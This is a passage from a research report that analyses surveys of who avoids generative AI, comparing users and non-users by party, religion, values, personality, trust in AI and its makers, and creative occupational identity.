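Pew's survey allows a rough test of whether refusal to use chatbots differs by party. In the survey, 51% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats did not use chatbots, while 13% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats had heard nothing about them. Assuming that nobody who had heard nothing about chatbots used them, 38% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats had heard of chatbots but did not use them. This group includes everyone who refuses to use chatbots, and it shows no party gap. But it also includes people who do not know how to use a chatbot or do not need one. Principled refusal could still be more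 common among Democrats, who distrust AI companies more, if a lack of interest or skill is more common among Republicans.

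## Religion

More religious people tend to be more anxious about AI, yet in several American samples they also use it more or ask it for advice more often. None of these studies directly measures whether people who avoid generative AI are more or less religious than everyone else.

### Religiosity and fear of AI

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that link religiosity to a negative view of AI. In the first, a nationally representative survey of 1,021 Chileans, more religious respondents were more anxious about AI. In the second, a survey of 411 religious Americans, more devout respondents saw AI as a greater threat. The abstract gives the direction of these associations but not their size. In a sample of about a thousand, even a correlation of 0.06 would pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the link could be real but weak.

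The American survey also tested three possible mediators, intermediate steps that might explain why religion and attitudes to AI are linked. The first was aversion to "playing God", the feeling that people should not do what belongs to God or nature. Many people object to human cloning for this reason, and building a machine that seems to think may strike them as similar. The second was the belief that God created humans in his own image, which gives humans a special status that a talking machine may appear to challenge. The third was moral progressivism, roughly the view that morality should change with the times. Presumably religious people hold this view less often, and people who are wary of moral change are also wary of AI.

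*God or the Machine?* concludes that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the relationship. The caution is justified because a survey cannot show whether these attitudes came before people's views of AI. Someone who already fears AI may be more likely to agree that its developers are playing God. The American sample also left out people with no religion, so it compares more and less devout believers rather than believers and atheists.

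Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an online survey, conducted in September 2025, of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. It found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of people with evangelical beliefs (those who strongly agreed with four statements about the Bible and salvation) and 55% of the rest. Attendance made less difference, with 26% of those who went at least four times a month saying they were not concerned, compared with 31% of those who went less often. But the question was about AI's influence on Christianity, and devout people care more about anything that might affect their religion, whatever they think of AI in general.

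### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026) expected religious people to be more open to a chatbot's moral advice, and found that they were. They ran two preregistered studies, with 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 in September 2025. Participants answered "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers measured religious behaviour by averaging how often people prayed and attended services, on the same scale.

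The correlation between religious behaviour and seeking moral advice from chatbots was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, so religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in advice-seeking. Among people of similar age, education, income, social status and political orientation, each extra point of religious behaviour went with 0.30 more points of advice-seeking in both studies. Someone who prayed and attended services daily would score about 1.8 points higher than a similar person who did neither. Without these controls, the increases per point were slightly larger, at 0.32 and 0.36.

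The best explanation Zheng and colleagues found is that religious people seek more moral advice in general. Participants reported how often they sought it from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. In the first study, each additional point of religious behaviour went with 0.256 more points of this general advice-seeking, and each additional point of general advice-seeking went with 0.882 more points of asking chatbots. Multiplying the two gives 0.226, the part of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots that general advice-seeking accounts for. The table divides up the whole link this way, before controlling for age, education and other factors.

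| Part of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Through seeking moral advice in general | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Through seeing chatbots as moral authorities | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Through the other traits in the model | −0.002 | 0.008 |
| Unexplained | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| Total | 0.317 | 0.357 |

The general habit accounts for 71% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. The model also included open-mindedness on moral issues and, in the second study, deference to authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike. The evidence for the path through seeing chatbots as moral authorities is weaker than it appears in the table, because religious people in the second study were not clearly more likely to see chatbots this way once the researchers controlled for age, politics and other factors.

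Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaire, which measured prayer, attendance, general advice-seeking and asking chatbots on the same frequency scale. Some people choose high numbers on any such scale. When Zheng and colleagues instead used people's ratings of their own religiousness, which were on a different scale, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.27. They were still positive, so the shared scale is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

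A larger problem for this question is that moral advice is a small part of what people use chatbots for. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day but never asks it a moral question would score 1, the same as someone who has never used a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their result may be specific to moral advice and not apply to technology adoption in general. They also recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so they could not reach people who are offline.

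*Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş. Actively thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations of films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. Cutright started from the idea that people often see both religion and AI as diminishing the role of humans. This explanation differs from a habit of seeking advice, although both could contribute. But accepting a recommendation that an experimenter presents is very different from choosing to use a chatbot at home.

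### How often Christians use AI

Barna, a polling firm specialising in religion, has twice found more AI use among Christians. Christian Today's *Christians more likely to use AI at work than non-Christians* reports an online survey from July and August 2023 in which 788 people answered a question about AI at work. Among them, 62% of Christians and 49% of non-Christians used it at least a little. These figures look too high, because in the Gallup workforce data in the previous section, only about two in five workers used AI more than once a year, even in 2024 and 2025. Barna counted people who answered "not very much" as users, and some of them may hardly have used AI.

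In November 2025, Barna surveyed 1,514 adults online and separated practising Christians from people who call themselves Christian but do not practise. Among practising Christians, 39% used AI often or very often at work, compared with 26% of all adults. The next table shows the answers about AI use in personal life, mostly as reported in Christian Today's *Research shows Christians are using AI more than others*. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the others. The figures for pastors come from a separate survey of 442 Protestant clergy.

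| Group | Very often | Often | Sometimes | Less or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 16% | 29% | 40% |
| Practising Christians | 26% | 18% | 24% | 32% |
| Pastors | 5% | 16% | 34% | 45% |

If these figures are right, practising Christians are underrepresented among people who use AI little or not at all. Their share of that group would be 0.8 (32/40) times their share of all adults, so if they made up 25% of adults, they would make up 20% of the group. Simply identifying as Christian does not seem to have the same association with use, since only 29% of non-practising Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives.

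However, these figures may be unreliable. Barna filled quotas for age, sex, race, region, education and income, which makes the whole sample resemble the country but does not ensure that the practising Christians in it are typical of practising Christians. In Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, which covers the same survey, 19% of practising Christians rated both the benefits and the risks of AI highly. So did 18% of Generation Z and 20% of millennials, but only 2% of baby boomers. Practising Christians would be unlikely to reach 19% if many of them were boomers with typical views, so those in the sample may have been unusually young. Some respondents may also agree with whatever they read. They would tend to say that AI is improving their lives, that it is a threat, that they use it very often and that their faith matters to them. Barna also carries out this research with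 Gloo, which runs a technology platform for churches and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Pastors use AI less often than the practising Christians in Barna's survey. Lifeway's study of pastors is more useful here because it separates those who avoid AI on purpose from those who ignore it. Lifeway interviewed 1,003 Protestant pastors by telephone in September 2025, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that 10% were regular users, 32% were experimenting, 18% were waiting for better examples of how it could help them, 18% were intentionally avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it.

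The 18% of pastors who intentionally avoid AI are close to what this report calls refusers. They made up 24% of Lutheran pastors and 20% of Baptists. By contrast, 18% of pastors in the holiness tradition were regular users. Most pastors who worried about AI had practical reasons, with 84% concerned that they would have to edit out errors. Fewer (55%) were concerned that God has always shared his word through people and AI is not a person. Evangelical pastors gave that theological reason only slightly more often than mainline ones (58% and 51%).

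Pastors write a lot, and churches publish many sermons, so pastors' habits could disproportionately affect a collection of unassisted writing. But pastors are a poor guide to religious people in general, because their professional reasons for being careful with a sermon do not apply to a churchgoer asking a chatbot about a boiler.

### Why the findings differ

A group can be highly anxious about AI and still use it a lot. In Barna's 2023 results, reported in *How U.S. Christians Feel About AI & the Church*, 28% of Christians were hopeful that AI could do positive things in the world, compared with 39% of non-Christians, although Christians reported more use of AI at work that year. In the 2025 survey, 66% of practising Christians said that AI was improving their lives and 57% said that it was a threat, so at least 23% said both. Among all adults, 57% also said that it was a threat.

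Christians' views of AI also seem to have changed. In 2024, the American Bible Society's annual survey found that practising Christians and people who engage closely with the Bible were more concerned about AI than the general public (The Christian Post, *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public*). By January 2026, people engaged with the Bible were more optimistic than others about the benefits of using AI (K-LOVE, *New Data*, 2026). Barna's figures moved in the same direction between 2023 and 2025, although the questions were not identical. Republicans also became less worried about AI over roughly the same years, and frequent churchgoers lean Republican, so the change may have as much to do with party as with faith. Zheng and colleagues controlled for politics, so it cannot explain their results.

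Comparisons of AI use by religion can mislead if they do not adjust for age. In Pew's figures, 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, which implies about 42% among younger adults. Suppose that 35% of religious people and 15% of non-religious people are 65 or over. Even if faith had no effect on use, the rate of non-use would then be 0.20 × (77 − 42), or about 7 percentage points, higher among religious people. A raw comparison in a representative sample might therefore show more non-use among religious people even if they were as likely as non-religious people of the same age to use chatbots, or more likely.

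Region may also matter. Among Lifeway's churchgoers, 63% in the South were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% in the Midwest. If Southerners are both more religious and more wary of AI, the link between religiosity and worry in a national survey will partly reflect where people live. Zheng and colleagues did not control for region, and the published Barna percentages have no controls.

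The comparison may not carry over to other countries either. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study in Poland and the United Kingdom, links higher religiosity to more trust in AI, whereas the Chilean survey links it to more anxiety. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians' emotions about AI were moderate and slightly positive on balance, while non-believers' emotions were the most varied and intense. If refusers are mainly people with strong negative feelings about AI, many of them could be secular even though the average non-believer views AI fairly positively.

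Contact with AI may also weaken religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes a preregistered experiment in which 1,400 people read about recent advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction, at least in the short term. If regular contact with AI has a lasting effect of this kind, non-users will end up more religious than users even if nobody avoids AI for religious reasons.

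### The missing comparison

No survey of randomly selected respondents appears to have published overall rates of generative AI use by religiosity, with or without controls. The American Bible Society's 2026 survey comes closest. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,649 adults from its randomly recruited panel, and 58% used AI at least a few times a year. The religious breakdown that K-LOVE reports covers a narrower use. Among people engaged with the Bible, 32% used AI for insights into it at least monthly. Their overall AI use is therefore at least 32%, but it could be above or below 58%.

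Bible engagement also varies by race and sex. Chandler (2026) reports in *Growth in Bible Use Reverses in 2026, but Trend Uncertain* that 29% of Black adults in the same survey were engaged with the Bible, compared with 16% of white adults. The figures were 20% for women and 15% for men. Any comparison of AI use between Bible-engaged adults and other Americans would have to account for these differences as well as age.

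A survey the size of Pew Research Center's could detect a difference in non-use as small as about three percentage points between the more religious half of its respondents and the less religious half. Barna's figures imply a larger gap, of at least eight points.

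## Personal values and trust in technology

Party and religion indirectly indicate what people consider important in life. To measure this directly, psychologists often use Shalom Schwartz's model, which distinguishes ten basic values in four groups.

| Group | Value | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
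| Conservation | Security | Safety, harmony and stability |
| | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success through competence |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
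| | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment |

Schwartz arranges the groups of values in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. People who care strongly about one group usually care less about the opposite one because the two are hard to combine. For example, it is hard to seek novelty while keeping to settled customs. Researchers have found this structure in more than 80 countries, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026).

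In Schwartz's original questionnaire, people rate how important each of 56 items, such as politeness or influence, is to them. In a shorter one with 21 items, they read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a man who thinks everyone should follow rules even when nobody is watching, and say how much each person resembles them.

Researchers average each respondent's answers for each value and usually subtract that person's average over all the items, because some people rate everything highly. Suppose Anna gives tradition a 5 and averages 5 overall, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3. Anna's score for tradition is 0 and Ben's is +1, so Ben counts as more traditional. Because the scores measure how people rank values relative to one another, non-users who score higher than users on one value must score lower on at least one other.

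### Values and ChatGPT use in Germany

The best evidence on how these values relate to AI use comes from MeMo:KI, a German series of opinion surveys about AI. In *AI and values*, Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff (2024) analysed an online survey of 1,025 adults from March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The sample represents German adults who use the internet at least occasionally. Respondents rated how well different descriptions fitted them, then answered questions about their acceptance of AI and their use of ChatGPT.

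| Value | People who rate it highly view AI | Who rates it more highly |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | More favourably | ChatGPT users |
| Hedonism | More favourably | ChatGPT users |
| Power | More favourably | ChatGPT users |
| Achievement | More favourably | No difference reported |
| Self-direction | More favourably | No major difference |
| Tradition | Less favourably | No major difference |
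| Conformity | No difference reported | Non-users |

Values were more closely related to opinions of AI than to use of ChatGPT. Germans who valued tradition tended to reject AI, but users and non-users valued tradition about equally. Similarly, Democrats and devout believers in the United States can be wary of AI without avoiding it. Based on these results, a collection of texts by non-users would reflect more concern with conformity and less with excitement, pleasure and influence, but not clearly more with tradition.

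Kero and colleagues report the direction of each difference but not its size. Some differences in use may also have been too small for the survey to detect, because few people had tried ChatGPT by then. If 15% of the sample had used it, a gap between users and non-users would have had to reach about 0.17 standard deviations to be statistically significant. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.)

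Age could also explain the differences. Older people tend to care more about conformity and less about excitement, and they were slower to try ChatGPT. Kero and colleagues do not report controlling for age, so the gaps they found may be smaller after adjusting for it.

No representative survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the German comparison. *An Analysis of Students’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* partly supports its findings. Students who valued autonomy, professional recognition and challenge were more open to ChatGPT, and these values resemble self-direction, achievement and stimulation. But this result concerns attitudes rather than use, and the German evidence was already stronger for attitudes. Since 2023, ChatGPT has changed from a novelty into an everyday tool. A love of new experiences probably has less influence on who uses it now, so the German differences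 in use may have shrunk.

### People who feel that AI conflicts with their values

Some people say that using AI goes against their values. Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson (2026) asked 215 people in the United States and Ireland about this in *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI*. They argue that trust and usefulness alone do not explain the use of language models for decisions well enough, and that personal values are a missing part of the explanation, but values had the smallest role of the three in their results.

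Heavin and colleagues measured how much people agreed that it is "a good idea" to use ChatGPT or a similar model to support their decisions. They added the three predictors to a regression one at a time and recorded how much of the variation in the answers the predictors explained together.

| Predictors in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Trust | 37.1% |
| Trust and usefulness | 45.1% |
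| Trust, usefulness and values | 47.3% |

Values added about two percentage points, partly because of the order of entry. The three predictors overlap (their correlations range from 0.56 to 0.71), and the last one entered adds only what the others leave unexplained. But the procedure selected trust first, which suggests that trust predicted the answers best on its own.

"Values" also means something different here than it does for Schwartz. The three items asked whether using ChatGPT ran counter to the person's values, did not fit their worldview or was inappropriate given their values. A devout traditionalist and an environmental campaigner could both agree strongly despite very different values. The items measure an objection to AI, possibly a moral one, but do not identify the value behind it.

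Heavin and colleagues describe their respondents as professionals, but they also recruited students, and 60% of all respondents were aged 18 to 24. Three quarters used ChatGPT at least occasionally. The results therefore mostly describe differences of opinion among young people who already used it between October 2023 and July 2024.

### Personality

Researchers have studied personality more than values. *Personality and acceptance as predictors of ChatGPT use* (de Winter, Dodou and Eisma, 2024) reports on two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, run in September 2023 and March 2024. The respondents came from more than 30 countries, most often South Africa and the United Kingdom. They rated how often they used ChatGPT from 1 (never) to 7 (every day).

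The second survey measured five broad personality traits and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people and plan strategically for one's own benefit. The adjusted correlations control for age, gender, education and country.

| Trait | Correlation with ChatGPT use | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.09 |
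| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | −0.09 | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that Machiavellianism accounts for about 5% of the variation in use. If the relationship is a straight line, users were roughly 0.40 standard deviations more Machiavellian than the 12.5% of the sample who never used ChatGPT. A randomly chosen user would then be more Machiavellian than a randomly chosen non-user about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. To estimate the gap, start with the non-users' score of 1 on the use scale, which had an average of 3.91 and a standard deviation of 1.85. That score is 1.57 standard deviations below average, which puts non-users 0.22 × 1.57, or about 0.35, standard deviations below average in Machiavellianism. Because non-users were a small share of the sample, users were only slightly above average, which brings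 the gap to about 0.40.

De Winter and colleagues expected this link because they thought some people would use ChatGPT secretly to get ahead at work or in their studies. Machiavellianism was indeed more strongly correlated with a relaxed attitude to undisclosed use, at 0.30. The link between Machiavellianism and ChatGPT use has probably weakened as more people use chatbots openly, although no newer measurement is available.

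Other studies do not find the same traits. *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models* (Petrova, 2026) describes a March 2023 survey of 784 people in China, in which only extraversion was directly linked to how often people used ChatGPT. All the respondents had already tried it, so the survey could not compare users with non-users. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, the links between personality and attitudes to ChatGPT varied between two samples and between men and women.

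Personality is also an imperfect guide to values. A trait is how someone usually behaves or feels, whereas a value is what they think is worth pursuing, so a timid person may still admire adventure. The two do overlap. People high in openness tend to value self-direction, and Machiavellian people presumably value power, which would fit the German finding that ChatGPT users valued power more than non-users did.

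However, the overlap weakens any conclusion about values. If openness correlates at 0.5 with self-direction, and self-direction is related to ChatGPT use only through openness, then multiplying 0.5 by the 0.18 correlation between openness and use gives a correlation of 0.09 between self-direction and use. A link that weak could easily go undetected in the German survey, so its finding of no major difference in self-direction does not contradict the personality results.

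### Trust in what AI produces

Users and non-users differ much more in whether they trust AI's answers than in any trait measured so far. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Respondents answered the question "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" and said how much they trusted the information AI provides. Because the question covered only personal use, people who used AI only at work count as never using it.

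| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 2% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 1% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 43% |

Across the three groups of users, an average of about 68% have some or a lot of trust, 48 percentage points more than among people who never use AI.

Education explains little of the 48-point gap in trust between users and non-users. In the same survey, 78% of college graduates used AI personally, compared with 50% of people who had not gone beyond high school, and graduates also trusted it more (61% compared with 41%). Suppose 35% of adults are graduates, 27% have some college education and 38% have none. If trust depended only on education, about 52% of users and 47% of non-users would trust AI's information, a gap of about 5 points. The same calculation for age gives a gap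 of less than one point. Income could explain a little more, since trust rises from 35% in the poorest households to 58% in the richest, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a single survey cannot show how much trust leads to use and how much use leads to trust. People who distrust AI have a reason to avoid it, and nearly half of the non-users Gottfried and colleagues studied cited doubts about accuracy as a major reason for not using it. But people who use a chatbot every day also learn which answers they can rely on, while people who have never used one must judge it by its reputation.

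Around two in five Americans who distrust AI's information use AI anyway. In NORC's survey, about 20% of adults use AI but have little or no trust in its information, and about 30% distrust it too but don't use AI.

A February poll by YouGov (2026) found a similar result: 63% of Americans had used AI, and 58% had little or no trust in it. Even if all of the 37% who had not used AI distrusted it, another 21% of Americans must have used it and distrusted it, which is at least a third of users.

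Users are even more cautious about letting AI make decisions. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than 10% would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Even if everyone willing to allow this were a user, about 86% of users would still be unwilling. Users and non-users are therefore unlikely to differ much on this question.

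### Trust in the companies

Most Americans distrust the companies behind AI, including some who use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Since 51% of adults in that survey never used chatbots, at least 9% of adults must have used chatbots and lacked this confidence, which is nearly a fifth of chatbot users. The true share is almost certainly larger, because the calculation assumes that every non-user distrusts the companies.

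The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) measured how far respondents trusted various groups to make decisions about AI. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, 44% trusted the chief executives of AI companies and 34% trusted Congress. These percentages appear to combine the answers "a lot" and "some". Even among these heaviest users, more than half did not trust the executives, although the NORC figures show that four in five daily users trust AI's information.

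Heavy users trusted Congress about as much as the public as a whole did (34% and 36%), so they do not seem to trust every institution. However, the comparison is between heavy users and everyone else, which includes occasional users as well as non-users.

Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity with AI has increased in every age group, yet trust in businesses to use it responsibly has declined. If using AI made people trust its developers, trust should have risen as use spread. People who use AI may still trust the companies more than people who do not.

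In autumn 2024, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues surveyed 11,259 people with experience of AI technologies for *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (2026). A positive attitude to AI consistently predicted trust in both AI and the companies, as did relatedness, the feeling of being connected to other people when using technology. Confidence in one's own ability to use AI predicted trust only in some countries. The sample contained no non-users, so these results cannot show how much users and non-users differ in trust.

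### General outlook or a view of AI in particular

Someone may avoid generative AI because they distrust machines in general, or because they have a poor opinion of generative AI itself. The distinction matters for a value refresh because text by people who distrust machines in general could shift a model's answers about cars, vaccines and online banking as well as AI, while text by people who only have a poor opinion of AI would mainly affect its answers about AI.

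The first survey by de Winter and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much each contributes. It measured how much people tend to trust machines in general, how effective they found ChatGPT, how many concerns they had about it, and whether they thought machines surpass humans at various tasks. The last column shows each correlation as a gap between users and non-users, converted using the same method as for Machiavellianism.

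| Measure | Correlation with ChatGPT use | Users minus non-users (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is effective | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Concerns about ChatGPT | −0.36 | −0.59 |
| Trust in machines generally | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Machines surpass humans | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The gap in general trust is less than half the gap in views of ChatGPT's effectiveness, and it explains only a small part of that larger gap. The correlation between the two measures was 0.45, so a difference of 0.36 standard deviations in general trust would predict a difference of 0.16 (0.45 × 0.36) in how effective people find ChatGPT, about a sixth of the 0.94 in the table. By the same calculation, general trust accounts for a quarter of the gap in concerns, where the correlation was −0.41. Among people with equal trust in machines, the correlation between finding ChatGPT effective and using it would still be about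 0.54.

General trust may matter more in the population as a whole than it did among these respondents. They came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and people who are deeply suspicious of technology would rarely sign up for it. A short questionnaire also measures general trust imprecisely, which makes the influence of trust look smaller.

Regular users could draw on their experience of ChatGPT, while de Winter and colleagues asked people with no experience of it to guess what they would think. Some of the gap in perceived effectiveness therefore results from using ChatGPT and is not a reason for starting. Either way, a collection of non-users' writing would contain the more sceptical view. On this evidence, between a sixth and a quarter of the difference in how users and non-users view ChatGPT comes from their general trust in machines, and the rest is specific to ChatGPT or to AI.

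## Views on creativity, work and occupational identity

*Occupational identity* is the degree to which people see their work, and doing it themselves, as part of who they are. A furniture maker who would rather cut every joint by hand than sell twice as many chairs has a strong occupational identity. It is weak in someone who works in a call centre only for the wages, and who would probably not mind if software did half the job for the same pay.

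A strong occupational identity could lead people to refuse generative AI in several ways. A translator may fear that she will lose her skill if a chatbot writes her first drafts. A novelist may feel that a book with AI-written passages is no longer his own, and a comic artist may expect other artists to shun her if she uses an image generator. All of them may also fear for their income, but that fear does not require any particular view of the work, and a call-centre worker could have it too.

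### Employees who leave AI tools unused

The best evidence on work in general comes from Gallup's survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp reports why some employees rarely or never use the AI that their organisations make available. The non-users among them are close to being refusers, because they have access to AI.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference (points) |
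|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 |
| Concerned about privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 |

The most common reason for avoiding generative AI, a preference for working as one does now, could reflect occupational identity or habit. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won’t use it*, describes a contract administrator who uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides because it took her time to learn the skill. A colleague might make his own slides because he doesn't want to learn another program, and both could truthfully say that they prefer to keep working as they do now.

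Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness separate the two groups more clearly than habit does. A quarter of infrequent users also said they were ethically opposed to AI, so opposition does not always stop people from using it. Managers also influence use. Among employees with AI available, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest.

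### How many creative workers use AI

If occupational identity leads to refusal, non-use should be common among people who write, draw or design for a living. Several surveys cover these groups. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) surveyed published novelists in the United Kingdom. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed illustrators, designers, tattoo artists and other paid visual artists. *A third of translators report losing work due to AI* (Books+Publishing, 2024) covers a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed journalists, and *2026 State of the Game Industry* (GDC, 2026), from the organisers of the Game Developers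 Conference, covers video game workers.

| Group | Source | Date | Respondents | Do not use generative AI for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK illustrators | Books+Publishing | Jan 2024 | Part of 787 | 88% |
| Visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | Jiang and colleagues | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | 378 | 85% |
| UK fiction writers | Books+Publishing | Jan 2024 | Part of 787 | 80% |
| UK non-fiction writers | Books+Publishing | Jan 2024 | Part of 787 | 75% |
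| UK novelists | Collett | Feb–May 2025 | 258 | 67% |
| Game industry workers | GDC | Published Jan 2026 | Over 2,300 | 64% |
| UK translators | Books+Publishing | Jan 2024 | Part of 787 | 63% |
| UK journalists | Thurman and colleagues | Aug–Nov 2024 | 1,004 | 16% (any AI) |

For comparison, Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that half of American employees use AI at work less than a few times a year. The table's figure is higher for every creative group except journalists, although the surveys differ in date, country and wording.

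The journalists are also the only group with a broadly representative sample. According to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI*, the Society invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take part. That means at most about 6% replied. GDC calls its own sample far from representative of the global industry. Jiang and colleagues recruited 35 artists at a convention or through trusted contacts and 343 through social media, where they asked for a portfolio or other proof that the person was a professional. This check screens out people who aren't professionals, but it doesn't prevent self-selection. The researchers told participants that the survey was about AI's impact on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with strong negative views.

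Such a bias could be large. Suppose 60% of visual artists never use generative AI, and they are three times as likely as the others to fill in a questionnaire about it. They would then make up (0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4), or 82%, of the respondents. The surveys show that many creative workers avoid AI, but the true shares could be much lower than those in the table.

Some respondents may also hide their AI use, even in an anonymous questionnaire, because they are used to concealing it. A game designer told GDC that they kept quiet about using AI for fear of a backlash, and an illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch with AI art.

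### Creative tasks and chores

Creative workers object much more to AI doing the work they consider their own than to AI helping with supporting tasks. University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* reports Collett's survey of novelists, in which 97% were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels and 87% about it writing even short sections. Fewer were extremely negative about using AI for editing (43%) or looking up general facts (30%). About 20% used AI to look up facts, and about 8% used it to edit text they had written without it.

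Many novelists avoid AI completely without objecting strongly to every use of it. In Collett's survey, 67% of novelists never use AI, but only 30% are extremely negative about using it to look up facts, so at least 37% never use it and are not extremely negative about that use. Most of the non-users also think AI does some good. Collett surveyed 74 publishers and literary agents as well, and 80% of all respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society. Even if every publisher and agent agreed, at least 74% of the novelists must have agreed too. At least 41% of novelists therefore never use AI but think it benefits parts of society, which is about three in five of those who never use it.

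People in the game industry divide tasks in a similar way. Of the 36% who used generative AI in their jobs, 81% used it for research or brainstorming and 47% for emails, scheduling and other daily tasks, but only 19% used it to generate assets such as images or sounds. This means about 17% of everyone surveyed used it for daily tasks and about 7% for assets. One solo developer told GDC that they could not compete without some AI but would never put its output into a game.

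Use and opinion also vary by role. GDC found that 58% of business professionals used generative AI, compared with 30% of people at game studios. Among visual and technical artists, 64% thought it was harming the industry, as did 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. The objection therefore extends beyond the roles usually called creative.

A third of the novelists use AI in their writing process, but mainly for tasks such as finding information, so they presumably still write most of their fiction without it.

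### Interviews with queer artists

The surveys measure how many people object but provide little evidence of how a view of art leads to refusal. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for about an hour each between March and May 2024. Their work included fan fiction, pottery, crochet, video games and electronic music. Eight never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes.

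Several of them saw art mainly as something that connects people. One gives pottery to friends as a sign of love, and another sees crocheting presents for his friends as a queer act, because American men do not learn to express affection that way. On this view, using a machine to produce the object faster misses the purpose of making it. A game designer described the joy of solving a problem alone, which an AI shortcut would remove.

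The artists also objected to developers training AI on other people's art without permission, and to employers replacing paid artists with AI. One artist felt guilty after once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, because she saw this as betraying the value she placed on the work of writers and artists. Another uses AI to look up information and edit pitch letters but said she would never use it to write her science fiction stories.

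The artists' attitudes toward generative AI did not exactly match their use of it. Nine of the 15 disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it, but one who liked it rarely used it, and one who was neutral never used it. Some enjoyed the strange, distorted images that early systems produced and lost interest when the images became realistic.

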